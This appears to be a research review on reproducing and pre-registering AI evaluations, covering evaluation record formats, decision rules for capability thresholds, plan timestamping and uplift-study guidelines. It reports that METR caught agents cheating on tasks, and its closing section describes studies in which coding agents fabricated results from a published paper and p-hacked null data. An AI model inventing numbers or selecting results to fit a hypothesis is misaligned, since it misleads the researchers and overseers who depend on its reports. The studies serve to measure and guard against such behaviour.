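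Unannounced updates to a model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters are harder to deal with, because they can change the average score. An outsider who gets 72% where the original team got 77% cannot tell whether the team made a mistake or the model changed. Evaluators can check for changes by sending the same questions at regular intervals, but with a small set of questions they will detect only large ones.

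Companies eventually retire their hosted models, and then nobody outside can rerun the tests. The old scores may still be used for years as a baseline for newer models. Gundersen and colleagues warned in 2024 that experiments on large companies' models could be almost impossible to reproduce independently, because neither the code nor the training data is public. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so evaluators who want a finding to outlast a hosted model can test an open-weight one alongside it.

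### Shared tools and shared records

Several groups have built tools that make evaluations easier to rerun and compare. AISI, the non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute created Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations that all run in the same program. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes lessons from eight months of maintaining the collection, which by then held more than 70 evaluations.

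A volunteer takes a published benchmark, writes a plan and rebuilds the test in the shared program. Others review the code and read the logs to check that no broken tool is holding the model back. The volunteer then runs a leading model on part of the benchmark, and the score has to come within 5% of the published one. Misses are fairly common, mainly because details such as the temperature or the exact service used to reach the model were not published. Some of the original code also had bugs.

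Cost limits how much these checks can show. Volunteers run the full benchmark if they can, but they often test a random 10–20% of it or stop after spending $100. A fifth of GPQA-Diamond is 40 questions. If a model scores 77% on the whole benchmark, its score on a sample of 40 has a standard error of almost 7 points, so even a perfect copy of the test would be off by over 5 points more than four times in ten. A bug that lowers the model's score by 3 points would be too small to detect.

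Repeating the questions reduces the standard error up to a point. Abbas and colleagues compare how much a model's answers to the same question vary, on average, with how much its scores differ between questions, and recommend enough repeats to make the first source of variation small compared with the second. If a third of the variance in the 77% score comes from the model's own inconsistency, one pass through the 198 questions gives a standard error of 3.0 points and five passes give 2.6. More passes can't bring it below 2.4, so reducing it further takes more questions.

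Every Eval Ever standardises how test results are recorded, rather than the tests themselves. It began at a workshop at NeurIPS 2024, and its organisers include researchers at IBM, Hugging Face and the Technical University of Munich. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a common format in which each record covers who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and how to interpret the score. Conversion tools translate the output of widely used testing programs, including Inspect, into this format. Nobody can delete a record once it is in the database, and if two results conflict, both stay visible.

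IBM Research reports that model providers named the platform that served their model only 2% of the time and disclosed settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time. The organisers also reran tasks from HELM, a public set of evaluations, and converted both sets of scores to a common format. The scores mostly matched, and they traced the differences to faults in procedure. Published scores can therefore be reproduced when the original evaluators keep good records.

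*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. One model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4" in different places, so the software first works out which names refer to the same model. It does the same for benchmarks and records which part of a benchmark each score refers to. Each card then marks missing settings and shows whether the score comes from the developer or an outsider and where reported scores disagree.

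Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting needed for a rerun was missing from 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outsider had reported on the same thing, the outsiders had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Some settings may be missing only from the database, since one that appears only in a paper's appendix is easy to miss when collecting scores from leaderboards. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 52% of cases.

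Score records do not show which questions the model got wrong, or why. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter by researchers in the field, argues for publishing results item by item in as much detail as possible. Anyone can then compare two models question by question and, if the models' full replies are included, mark those replies again under a different rule.

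For agents, the full log includes each command the model issued and what came back. METR's reviewers used such logs to find out which successful runs were cheating. Salunkhe and colleagues publish the logs of their runs, and their grading model recalculated scores from the saved outputs without repeating the experiments. Reusing saved outputs also saves money. Every Eval Ever estimates that reproducing the scores in its database could cost up to $370,000, not counting agents, reasoning models or repeated runs, which are much more expensive. However, publishing logs can expose private information, and it reveals test questions that the evaluator may want to keep secret.

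### What would count as raw data?

Psychologists have measured how much reproducibility depends on which records researchers share. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that the Institute for Replication had try to reproduce 64 articles published in the journal *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the researchers' final dataset, the table of numbers used in the last statistical analysis, but only 28.4% from the raw data.

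The missing steps are those between the raw and final data, where researchers clean the data, exclude participants and construct variables. The final data was fully available for 74.6% of the articles, but the raw data and the cleaning scripts were each fully available for only 46.3%. Much of the gap therefore comes from unshared files. If every full success came from an article with all the relevant data, the success rate among such articles was about 78% from the final data and 61% from the raw data.

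Clear instructions may matter too. Fourteen of the 16 packages with clear instructions were fully reproducible from the final data, compared with about half of the others. Brodeur and colleagues caution that careful researchers probably write both better instructions and better code. An analysis that can be rerun may still be wrong, and about a quarter of all the reports flagged a problem that could affect the estimates or their interpretation.

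In an AI evaluation, the final dataset would be a table with a mark for each question, from which anyone can recompute the 77%. The raw data would be everything the model received and wrote, including failed requests, refusals and, for an agent, each action it took. Between the two, the evaluator cleans the data by deciding how to extract the answer from a reply, whether to retry after an error and what to do with runs in which the model cheated. The decision about cheating alone changed METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of several. Other researchers can revisit these decisions only if they have the logs.

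AI evaluators can question the same model again as long as it still exists, whereas psychologists cannot bring back the same participants in the same state of mind. Once the model is gone, the logs are the only raw data left. Others can use them to score the model's replies again, but not to find out what it would have done with a different prompt.

Even a complete archive of the reported run leaves out the prompts and models that the team tried and dropped, a gap that Vaccaro noted. Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave pilot runs and commitments made before the test out of the cards, because evaluators rarely publish the information needed to fill in those fields. They expect teams to record this information elsewhere, through systems such as pre-registration.

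## What does a pre-registered AI evaluation contain?

Vaccaro's pre-registration template has a field for discarded prompts and another for the rule researchers will use to draw a conclusion from the score. She designed it for behavioural experiments on AI agents, but most of its fields suit any evaluation.

Suppose a company has promised to restrict access to its AI agent if the agent reaches a 50% success rate on 60 hacking tasks. Before the test, the company fills in the template.

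| Field | What the researchers state | Entry for the 60-task test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, how and when they access it | Dated version, through the developer's own service, 2–6 March |
| Prompts | Full text, word for word | One prompt, attached |
| Settings and budget | Temperature, seeds, token and time limits, retries | Temperature 1, 10 million tokens and one attempt per task |
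| Pilot tests | Prompts and models tried, and what the team learned | 12 prompts, tried on 15 other tasks |
| Outcome and decision rule | Main measure, statistical test, what result leads to what conclusion | Share of the 60 tasks solved, and a rule for comparing it with 50% |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | Whether to exclude, retry, fill in or count separately | Rerun a crashed attempt once, then count it as a failure |
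| Grader | Model version, its prompt, what to do when graders disagree | A script checks for a secret string, and a person reads the log of every success |
| Robustness checks | Every variant, and how to combine the results | Two further prompts, with all three scores reported |
| Stages | Fixed if–then rules | If the agent solves over 90% of the pilot tasks, use the harder reserve set |
| Sharing | What the team will release, and where | Scores and code in a public repository, logs to a government institute |

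For an open-weight model, Vaccaro also wants an identifier for the exact weights file and the quantisation, a reduction in numerical precision that lets a model run on cheaper hardware. Her list of researcher choices includes the agent's memory and tools, so the company should fix its scaffold in advance too. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for testing AI research agents, extends registration to the tools, the baseline and the stopping procedure. Every confirmatory test that a team starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for statistical error, even if the team never finishes it, so abandoning an unpromising run and starting again uses up more of the allowance.

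Vaccaro considers pilot testing legitimate as long as the plan discloses it. In the example, the company tuned its prompt on 15 other tasks, so the tuning should not inflate the score on the 60 evaluation tasks.

A pre-registration needs a rule for scoring refusals because the choice affects what the evaluation measures. An agent that declines to hack a server may still be able to do it. Counting refusals as failures measures what a customer gets from the agent as sold, while excluding them comes closer to measuring its ability. Researchers who use a language model as a grader also have to register its version and prompt, because the order of the answers can bias such graders and their behavior can change between versions.

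The team has to report every robustness check it listed, and should say beforehand how it will combine the results. Otherwise, if three prompts give success rates of 60%, 52% and 48%, the team could point to the 48%, even though the average is above the company's threshold and the worst case for safety is 60%.

Some designs have to adapt to early results. Vaccaro allows this if the researchers write the rules beforehand, such as a rule to lengthen the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20%. Researchers can also depart from the plan if they disclose and justify the change. Finally, they attest that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro concedes that this does not guarantee honesty, though it makes breaking the commitment more damaging to a researcher's reputation.

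### One score, three verdicts

The agent solves 36 of the 60 tasks, or 60%, with an exact binomial 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 72%. Whether the company must now restrict access depends on what it meant by reaching a 50% success rate.

| Rule for restricting access | Tasks the agent must solve | Verdict at 36 | Chance of restriction if the true rate is 40% | If it is 50% | If it is 60% |
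|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate above 50% | 31 | Restrict | 4% | 45% | 93% |
| Lower bound above 50% | 39 | Do not restrict | under 0.1% | 1% | 26% |
| Upper bound not below 50% | 22 | Restrict | 74% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Each of these rules is defensible. The lower-bound rule requires strong evidence that the agent is over the threshold before the company applies the restriction, and the upper-bound rule requires strong evidence that it is under the threshold before the company can avoid applying it. But if the company chooses a rule after seeing the score, it can choose the verdict for any result from 22 to 38 tasks, because at least one rule triggers the restriction and another does not. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would score in that range 97% of the time.

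Factory engineers face the same problem when they approve a production process whose measured quality has to exceed a threshold. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) shows that when the true quality is exactly at the threshold, a point-estimate rule approves the process about half the time. A lower-bound rule reduces mistaken approvals, which protects the customer. In a test of dangerous abilities, where a high score is bad, an upper-bound rule gives the public the same protection.

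*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) connects the choice to costs. If a wrong approval costs λ times as much as a wrong rejection, the engineers should accept a probability of failure of at most 1/(1 + λ). In the AI example, approval means leaving access unrestricted. With λ = 1 the limit is 50%, which gives the point-estimate rule. With λ = 39 it is 2.5%, the share that a 95% interval leaves above its upper end, so the result is the upper-bound rule. The lower-bound rule corresponds to λ = 1/39. A company that registers it is therefore acting as if a needless restriction were 39 times as costly as a missed danger. (The correspondence is approximate, because it relies on a normal approximation.)

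A lower bound makes more sense when the evaluator is claiming a success. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* requires the lower bound on a research agent's improvement over the baseline to reach a minimum useful gain, which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the agent succeeded.

Even a plan that names the lower-bound rule leaves some room for choice:

- **Method.** If the agent solves 38 tasks, the exact binomial interval starts just below 50%, while another standard interval, the Wilson interval, starts just above it.
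- **Sides.** A one-sided 95% bound lowers the number of tasks required from 39 to 37.
- **Failed runs.** If four of the 24 failures were software crashes and the company drops them, the score becomes 36 out of 56, or 64%. The exact lower bound then rises just above 50%, and the same 36 successes trigger the restriction.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts define and agree on capability thresholds in the design phase, because disputes are far less damaging then than at the final assessment. Published evaluations often don't make their decision rule clear. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, but the developer of PRML, a tool for registering evaluation criteria, reports on the funding site Manifund that a reader could work out the decision rule in only three of its 29 case studies. The developer is raising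 money to address this problem, but has published a record for each case study so that others can check the count.

A rule fixed early can still be a poor one. With 60 tasks, the lower-bound rule would miss an agent with a true success rate of 60% about three times in four. The company would need around 110 tasks for a score of 60% to put the exact lower bound above 50%. If it publishes the plan before the test, outsiders can point this out while there is still time to add tasks.

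### PREP-Eval's six phases

Vaccaro's template lists what goes into the plan. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, set out a procedure for the whole evaluation, with registration about halfway through. They adapted its structure from a protocol that data-mining teams have used since the late 1990s. It has six phases:

1. **Goals and objectives.** The team states the purpose of the project, what it will measure and how precise the result must be. It also takes stock of resources and risks.
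2. **Evaluation design.** The team compares existing methods, chooses among them or builds a new one, and specifies the analysis.
3. **Project plan.** The team circulates a plan for comment (3.1) and submits it to a time-stamped repository (3.2).
4. **Data collection.** The team checks its set-up with pilot tests (4.1), runs the full test and cleans the data.
5. **Data analysis.** The team explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and tests how robust the results are.
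6. **Conclusions and review.** The team draws conclusions, reviews how the process went and decides what to do next. It then completes the registration with a final report that documents and explains every deviation from the plan (6.4).

The first phase separates the purpose from the measurements, which helps expose a mismatch between them. The purpose of the company's test is to decide whether to restrict access, while its technical objective is to estimate a success rate on 60 tasks. A team that started with the tasks might never ask whether success on them is good evidence about real attacks.

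Carro and colleagues place pilot tests after registration, whereas Vaccaro expects most piloting to happen before it and to be disclosed in the plan. Under PREP-Eval, a team may therefore register a prompt, find in phase 4 that it doesn't work, and replace it. The team may also adjust the analysis plan in phase 5, after a first look at the data. Carro and colleagues accept any deviation that the team explains clearly. This is realistic, since first plans often contain mistakes, but most of the protection then depends on the final report. If the company switched from the upper-bound rule to the lower-bound rule after seeing 36 successes, it could comply with PREP-Eval by reporting the switch and giving a reason. Readers could then apply the original rule themselves. When a safety commitment depends on the result, the registered rule should bind the company regardless of the explanation.

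The registration can be public or private. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages teams from registering a study they have already run, because reviewers may ask for changes. If reviewers ask for ten more tasks, for example, a team that has already finished the test would have to run it again. Private registration also discourages this if an auditor or review board can insist on changes.

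PREP-Eval includes six worked applications. Five apply the protocol to studies that had already been published and the sixth is hypothetical, so none compares a plan registered in advance with the results that followed. Carro and colleagues advise against using the protocol for purely exploratory work, for well-established routine tests and under very short deadlines. They also do not specify how to use results when deciding whether to deploy a model, so a team with a commitment like the company's would have to add that part of the plan.

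### When people are the subjects

PREP-Eval does not fit human uplift studies well. These studies measure how much access to an AI system improves people's performance compared with, for example, an internet search. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for uplift studies in which researchers give AI access to people chosen at random and compare their results with those of a control group. The guidelines are drawn mainly from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Some resemble Vaccaro's fields, such as those on exact model versions and on separating confirmatory from exploratory analysis, while others are necessary because the subjects are people.

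People differ in skill, and they don't always do what the experimenter assigned them to do. The guidelines therefore recommend measuring experience with AI and expertise in the subject before randomising, randomising within groups of similar people, and tracking AI use objectively, for example with activity logs. Suppose using AI raises a participant's score by 10 points, but only 95% of the AI group use it, and 25% of the control group use a chatbot of their own. The measured difference is 0.95 × 10 − 0.25 × 10, or 7 points. The registered main analysis should compare the groups as assigned, which gives 7. A secondary analysis can correct for actual use by dividing by 0.70, the difference in usage rates, which gives 10. In a test of whether AI helps novices do something dangerous, reporting only the 7 would understate the danger.

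The two groups should also have the same interface, apart from the AI itself, so that the effect of a better interface is not mistaken for the effect of a better model. Participants usually know whether they are using AI, but graders don't have to. The guidelines recommend removing identifying details from the work, shuffling its order and measuring how well the graders agree.

The plan must name a single primary outcome, or a weighted combination of outcomes, that defines success. For new causal claims about AI, the guidelines set a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, on the grounds that early studies set precedents in a young field. Without better evidence, researchers should plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, a trial needs about 175 people per group at the usual threshold and about 296 at the stricter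 one. Checking whether the effect differs between novices and experts takes about four times as many people, or nearly 1,200 per group at the stricter threshold.

Other guidelines protect participants. Researchers should list possible harms in advance, including lost skills and over-reliance on the AI, and look for them in both groups. They should get informed consent that covers the logging of interactions, and decide beforehand what would make them pause or stop the trial.

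The guidelines grade transparency in four levels. At the first level, researchers disclose which practices they followed, and at the second they share the materials. At the third, an independent party verifies that the code runs and that the plan is complete and was time-stamped before data collection. The fourth covers repeating the work, with the same data or with new participants. The framework has had no pilot or systematic review, and nobody has shown that following it improves studies. It offers no lighter version for small teams, because a study with, for example, a strong pre-registration but too few participants still gives weak evidence.

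### Proving when the plan existed

Readers also need evidence that the plan is older than the results. Vaccaro recommends registering on OSF Registries, a free public service run by the non-profit Center for Open Science. According to Scientifically Sound's *The Open Science Framework, Part 1* (2018), OSF creates a frozen, time-stamped copy that nobody can edit or delete. Researchers can withdraw a registration, but its basic metadata stays visible. They can also keep the plan hidden for up to four years. The Center for Open Science's *Important Update to Registrations on OSF* describes a rule that every registration made since June 2015 becomes public either immediately or when that period ends.

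Researchers who use OSF will need another place to store their data, code and logs. On 16 November 2026 the Center for Open Science stopped accepting new OSF projects, the workspaces that hold such files, and existing projects become read-only after 19 February 2027. Registrations continue unchanged, and the centre advises linking them to files held elsewhere.

If a plan has to stay private for longer, or contains test details that nobody should publish, the team can publish a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 64 characters long for SHA-256, the most common choice. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and there is no practical way to reconstruct the file from the string or to make a second file that matches it. When the team later releases the plan, anyone can hash it and compare the two strings.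 A very short plan needs some random text added before hashing, because an outsider could otherwise hash "threshold 50%", "threshold 60%" and so on until one matched.

A hash contains no date, so someone other than the team has to record when it existed. Adams (2001), in *RFC 3161*, describes the internet standard for this, in which a trusted third party certifies that a piece of data existed before a particular time. Researchers have tried several arrangements:

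- In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), the researchers registered hashes of their study files on OSF at four milestones and made the registrations public with the first version of the paper. Readers can check the released plan against the first hash.
- In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), the researchers used a free service that records hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. For three steps of the study, the time-stamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so only the researchers' own logs show that the plans came first.
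- In *LuthorSQL* (2026), the researchers relied on the save times in their own private repository. One plan first appears there together with its results, and they say that they will use an external registry in future.

Gaps of a few minutes between registration and result matter because a model can finish a test in that time. In *LuthorSQL*, several results followed their registrations by five to seven minutes.

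A certified date shows only that the plan existed by then. A team could have run the test privately beforehand, or could depart from the plan afterwards. Tying the plan to the run can address the second problem. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the researchers saved the rules for their main test, started the run 18 seconds later, and had the run's log record which version of the rules it used. They disclose that they drafted the plan for an earlier run while that run was under way, though before reading any of its output. PRML hashes nine fields of a plan and obtains an independent time-stamp, but its developer says it still lacks a standard way to link the plan to evidence from the run.

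A team can also publish several hashes and later reveal only the plan that suits its results. The company in the example could write three plans, one for each rule, and have all three certified on the same morning. After the agent solved 36 tasks, the company could release only the plan with the lower-bound rule, and its hash and date would both be genuine. Registering on OSF makes this harder because the other two plans would eventually become public, whereas a bare hash can stay unexplained forever. If a team relies on hashes alone, readers need a complete list of the hashes it has published, with each plan released or its absence explained.

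## Does pre-registration work when a test can be rerun in seconds?

A team that can run its test in a few minutes can run it before registering the plan, and some researchers conclude that registering AI experiments is pointless. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) ran classic economics experiments on language models instead of people. Horton, who wrote the first version alone, argued there that registries work because a conventional experiment has a high fixed cost. He found it hard to see the benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment".

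A psychologist who registers a study of 400 people probably couldn't have afforded to run it ten times beforehand, so the registration is decent evidence that the plan came first. A registration for a one-dollar experiment is much weaker evidence. Horton's alternative was "push button" reproducibility, in which anyone can copy the code, rerun the experiment and check whether a small change in wording alters the result.

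The 2026 version of the paper proposes two remedies for what it calls prompt hacking. Researchers should publish all their code, and they should show their results under many variations of the prompt, including some that they only partly control. In one experiment, GPT-4 played people of various political views and judged whether a shop could fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. The researchers then put the question in ten other languages, had GPT-4 write ten variants of it, and had it write ten more designed to change the answers. They report that the effects survived. (All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the experiments.)

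Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion from the ease of rerunning tests, because it lets researchers run searches that readers don't see. She thinks registration has to restrain researchers now that the effort of running a test no longer does. She compares this to PROSPERO, a registry for reviews that pool published studies. Reanalysing published studies also takes few resources, and scientists widely endorse registering these reviews because reviewers have so much freedom in choosing which studies to include.

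Both sides agree that hidden searching is a problem, but they disagree about whether registration can prevent it. The PROSPERO comparison doesn't settle this, because wide endorsement is not evidence that a registry works, and a careful systematic review takes months, so few people would complete ten in private before registering one.

### The other objections

Vaccaro separately considers the objection that a researcher could privately try everything, register the version that worked, and present the rerun as a confirmation. Her remedy is the field for pilot tests in her template. She thinks a lie there is easier to detect if researchers also share raw outputs.

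How much a private search matters depends on what is new in the registered run. Suppose a researcher tries 14 prompts on a model that has no real bias, finds one that gives p = 0.03, registers it and runs it again. If the rerun uses the same questions at temperature 0, the model will give nearly the same answers and repeat the fluke. If the rerun uses new questions, a fluke will come out significant again only about one time in twenty. New questions don't help if the prompt pushes the model towards an answer, because it will do the same on the new questions. Testing another prompt or model could expose that kind of false result.

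Another objection is that any single registered specification is arbitrary. Vaccaro's own simulation of 2,430 specifications showed that the result of one is a poor guide to the rest. She accepts this limitation and suggests registering a set of models and prompts, with a rule for combining the results, such as reporting the worst case. Easy reruns help here, because an AI evaluator can often run 30 versions of an experiment, which a psychologist rarely could.

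Registration might also discourage chance discoveries. Discover magazine quotes a researcher whose manipulation had no effect, but who noticed an unexpected and statistically reliable pattern in the control trials. The researcher believed that under the rules the study was now worthless, and that using the data for anything else "borders on scientific fraud". Vaccaro replies that registration only requires researchers to label such a finding as exploratory. This answer works better for AI experiments than for psychology, because an evaluator who notices something odd can often register a follow-up and run it on new questions the same day.

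Vaccaro argues that researchers can register an error measure or a data split as easily as a p-value, in reply to some researchers' objection that registration suits significance tests, whereas much AI work is about prediction. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, shows why registering these choices might be useful. A model that predicts whether a social media post will get at least ten reposts can be nearly 100% accurate, because very few posts do. A model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. A team that drifts from predicting the number to predicting whether a post reaches ten will appear to have solved the problem, even if it never looked at the test data. Registering the goal makes the drift visible, but it doesn't guarantee that the goal was sensible.

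Many machine-learning researchers think open code is enough, which is close to Horton's position. Vaccaro points out that published code contains only the final configuration, and argues that relying on it puts the burden of checking on the wrong people. Reviewers with deadlines are unlikely to test alternative prompts, while the original team already knows what it tried. Horton's case is good for one-dollar experiments, since a single sceptic with the code could try 100 prompts in an afternoon, but weaker for agent tests that use 10 million tokens per task.

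Registration could fill a gap in Horton and colleagues' other remedy, showing many variations. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers also choose which robustness checks to run and report. A hand-picked set of variations can make a fragile result look stable.

### Registering for a model that nobody can use yet

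Thomas and colleagues argue that registration protects a psychology study because the data don't exist when the researcher commits to a plan. Researchers can collect data from an existing language model at any time, so they propose testing one that hasn't been released yet. The researcher works out the procedure using current models, registers it with a list of eligible future models, and runs the registered analysis on the first eligible model released.

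The list has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming model families, setting limits such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and saying what happens if a company launches a new family. The plan should also include a rule for abandoning a model that gives too many unreadable answers, as Thomas and colleagues did when more than half of a model's answers were invalid.

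They tested the idea on two tasks in which the correct conclusion was that there was nothing to find:

- **Reviews.** The model labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. Public chatbots didn't exist in 2020, so the true share of AI reviews should be zero. A false effect meant that the model labelled at least 3% as AI.
- **Diets.** The model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. A dishonest researcher might want the second day to look lower, to show that a diet programme worked. There was no programme, and in the full dataset the second day was lower 50% of the time. A false effect meant that the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

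They ran both tasks on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, in 11 configurations. Some configurations were neutral, and others nudged the model, for example by describing the diet programme as promising. Several changed only the sampling settings or gave the model ten items at once. Fourteen of the models came out before 25 March 2026, when Thomas and colleagues registered their own study, and six came out afterwards.

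For each false effect, they checked whether the same configuration also produced one on the next model to be released.

| | Reviews | Diets |
|---|---|---|
| Usable results (one model in one configuration) | 197 | 184 |
| False effects | 23 (12%) | 44 (24%) |
| False effects that recurred on the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| False effects that did not recur | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |

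The 95% intervals for the last row are wide, at 54% to 88% for reviews and 58% to 84% for diets. In the registered run, the first eligible model was xAI's Grok 4.20, released six days after registration. Seven configurations had produced false effects on the model before it, but six of them did not on Grok 4.20.

Thomas and colleagues also considered a researcher who chooses strategically which configuration to register. Registering the one with the largest false effect on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far, still failed at least 60% of the time. Among models from a single company, the failure rate fell to as low as 50%, although some of these subsets were very small.

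To check that the safeguard didn't hide real effects, the researchers resampled the diary pairs to create true effects, with the second day lower in 55% to 95% of cases. The next model detected these effects about as often as the original model did when retested on resampled pairs. The confidence intervals overlapped at every effect size, which is reassuring but doesn't prove the rates are equal.

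The drawback is a delay. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days (median 10.3) for the next eligible model. Based on the release dates, a researcher who accepted only OpenAI's models would have waited about 38 days on average.

### How many of the false effects were luck?

The diet task has a low threshold of 53%. A model choosing at random between the two days in each of the 100 pairs would pick the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of runs. Most of these chance results would disappear if the test were rerun, with the same model or a new one. The usual standard of statistical significance would require 59%, which only two of the 184 usable results reached. Thomas and colleagues deliberately chose the lower threshold to make small shifts visible with only 100 items.

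A false effect on one diet model also barely predicted a false effect on the next. After a false effect, the next model produced one 27% of the time, compared with 24% for all usable results. The protocol's 73% success rate is therefore about what one would expect if the original false effects had occurred by chance.

Accidents can come from the model giving slightly different answers each time, or from its mistakes happening to favour the second day in these particular 100 pairs. Two of the published configurations allow a rough check of the first source. They use the same prompt at temperature 0 and differ only in top-p, a setting that restricts the model to its likeliest words. At temperature 0 this should change nothing, so they are almost the same test run twice. Their scores differed by about 2 points on average, which is a lot when the bar is only 3 points above the true value. Of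 the 12 false effects the two configurations produced, 4 were absent from the near-identical run on the same model, and 7 did not recur on the next model. These are small numbers, but noise between runs seems to account for a good part of the protocol's apparent success.

Checking the second source would require new diary pairs. Thomas and colleagues retested the same model on resampled pairs only when they had created a true effect of 55% or more. They didn't do this at 50%, where the false effects occur, so the study doesn't separate the benefit of a new model from the benefit of measuring again. If new pairs alone would remove most false effects, a researcher could register the plan and test the current model on new pairs the same day, without waiting for a new model.

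Changing the model clearly affected some of the review results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11 to 13 of the 100 reviews as AI in all three configurations that sent them in batches of ten, and none when it received them one at a time. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. The next usable model in each configuration labelled none of them as AI. Switching models exposed this error, which new reviews would probably not have done.

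Other false effects persisted across models. One review prompt described AI detection as promising and told the model how to weigh generic phrasing. With this prompt, five successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, crossed the 3% bar, and GPT-5.5 was the first that did not. A researcher who listed only OpenAI's models could have registered that prompt and confirmed a false claim four times in a row. In the diet task, the prompt with worked examples produced eight false effects, and five recurred on the next model. The protocol is weakest against prompts that push most models the same way, and a determined researcher would look for those. Thomas and colleagues advise against listing models from only one company, and a reader would see such a list in the registration.

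Pre-registration still matters if researchers wait for a newer model, even one that makes fewer mistakes. Four of the six models released after the study's registration still had at least one configuration that produced a false effect, and someone free to search those models would have found it.

The protocol suits research that uses a model as a measuring instrument, for example to label reviews or diaries, and makes claims about those texts. It doesn't suit a test of whether one particular model is dangerous, because the next model is a different subject, so the evaluator would need new tasks for the same model. The protocol also can't prevent anyone with early access to a model from testing it before registering. xAI almost certainly had a working Grok 4.20 on 25 March, so its staff could have tried out configurations on it first.

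### The record in psychology

Registration has a longer history in psychology, but the evidence that it works there is mixed. Vaccaro reports that registered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones, and regards this as an early sign of success. The difference could arise because registration stops researchers from selecting flattering results, but also because careful researchers are more likely to register, or because people mostly register studies of doubtful claims.

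Matching each registered study with a similar unregistered one reduces these problems. *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration* (Conway, 2026) cites a comparison of 193 registered studies with 193 matched unregistered ones, which found that registration did not improve scientific reporting. A comparison of that size can miss modest benefits. If 60% of the unregistered studies had positive results, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a share 14 percentage points lower among the registered studies, but less than a 20% chance of detecting one 5 points lower.

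Conway, an outspoken critic of registration, compares the movement to a religion. After reading evidence that its supporters sent him, he accepted that registration can have a small but important function. He also argues that the case for registration fails if psychology never had a replication crisis, but the results of the 2015 replication project make it hard to argue that nothing was wrong. In AI research, the case for registration doesn't depend on psychology's history, because researchers can directly measure how easily selection produces false results.

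Registration can't do much if nobody compares the plan with the paper. *the preregistration halo*, a blog post, describes a paper about whether rigorous methods make findings easier to replicate. The researchers wrote that they had registered all their confirmatory tests, but the registered plan doesn't mention the analysis behind the claim in the paper's title. The post suggests that the reviewers never checked. This single case fits the earlier finding that many registered studies left out conditions or outcome measures. A reader who trusts a result more because it is labeled "preregistered" may be worse off than one who knows there was no plan.

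### When an AI agent does the analysis

Researchers increasingly hand analysis to AI agents, which can try many specifications in a single session. Thomas and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which such systems often p-hacked without human direction. How much the agents are encouraged to p-hack matters, though, and newer experiments vary this.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to try alternative approaches and choose the result closest to the published one. In one case, both agents had correctly concluded that they could not complete an analysis, but under the new instruction they invented plausible results, filling the gaps with numbers from the published paper.

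*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports subtler changes when agents were told to choose the defensible result that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code planned less explicitly. In 5 of 20 runs, Codex used a rule that counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two coefficients was significant, compared with 1 of 20 runs under the ordinary prompt. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, but such a rule can nearly double the false positive rate without relaxing any threshold.

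Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, applied much milder pressure. They simulated trials of a job-support programme with 2,000 participants, nine outcomes measured at two points in time, and no effect on any of them. The prompt asked for a "compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study" and also told the agent to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. The share of trials in which each agent reported p ≤ 0.05 was:

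- GPT-6-Luna: 98%
- GPT-6.1-Sol: 88%
- Claude Sonnet 5.5: 74%
- Claude Opus 5.5: 54%

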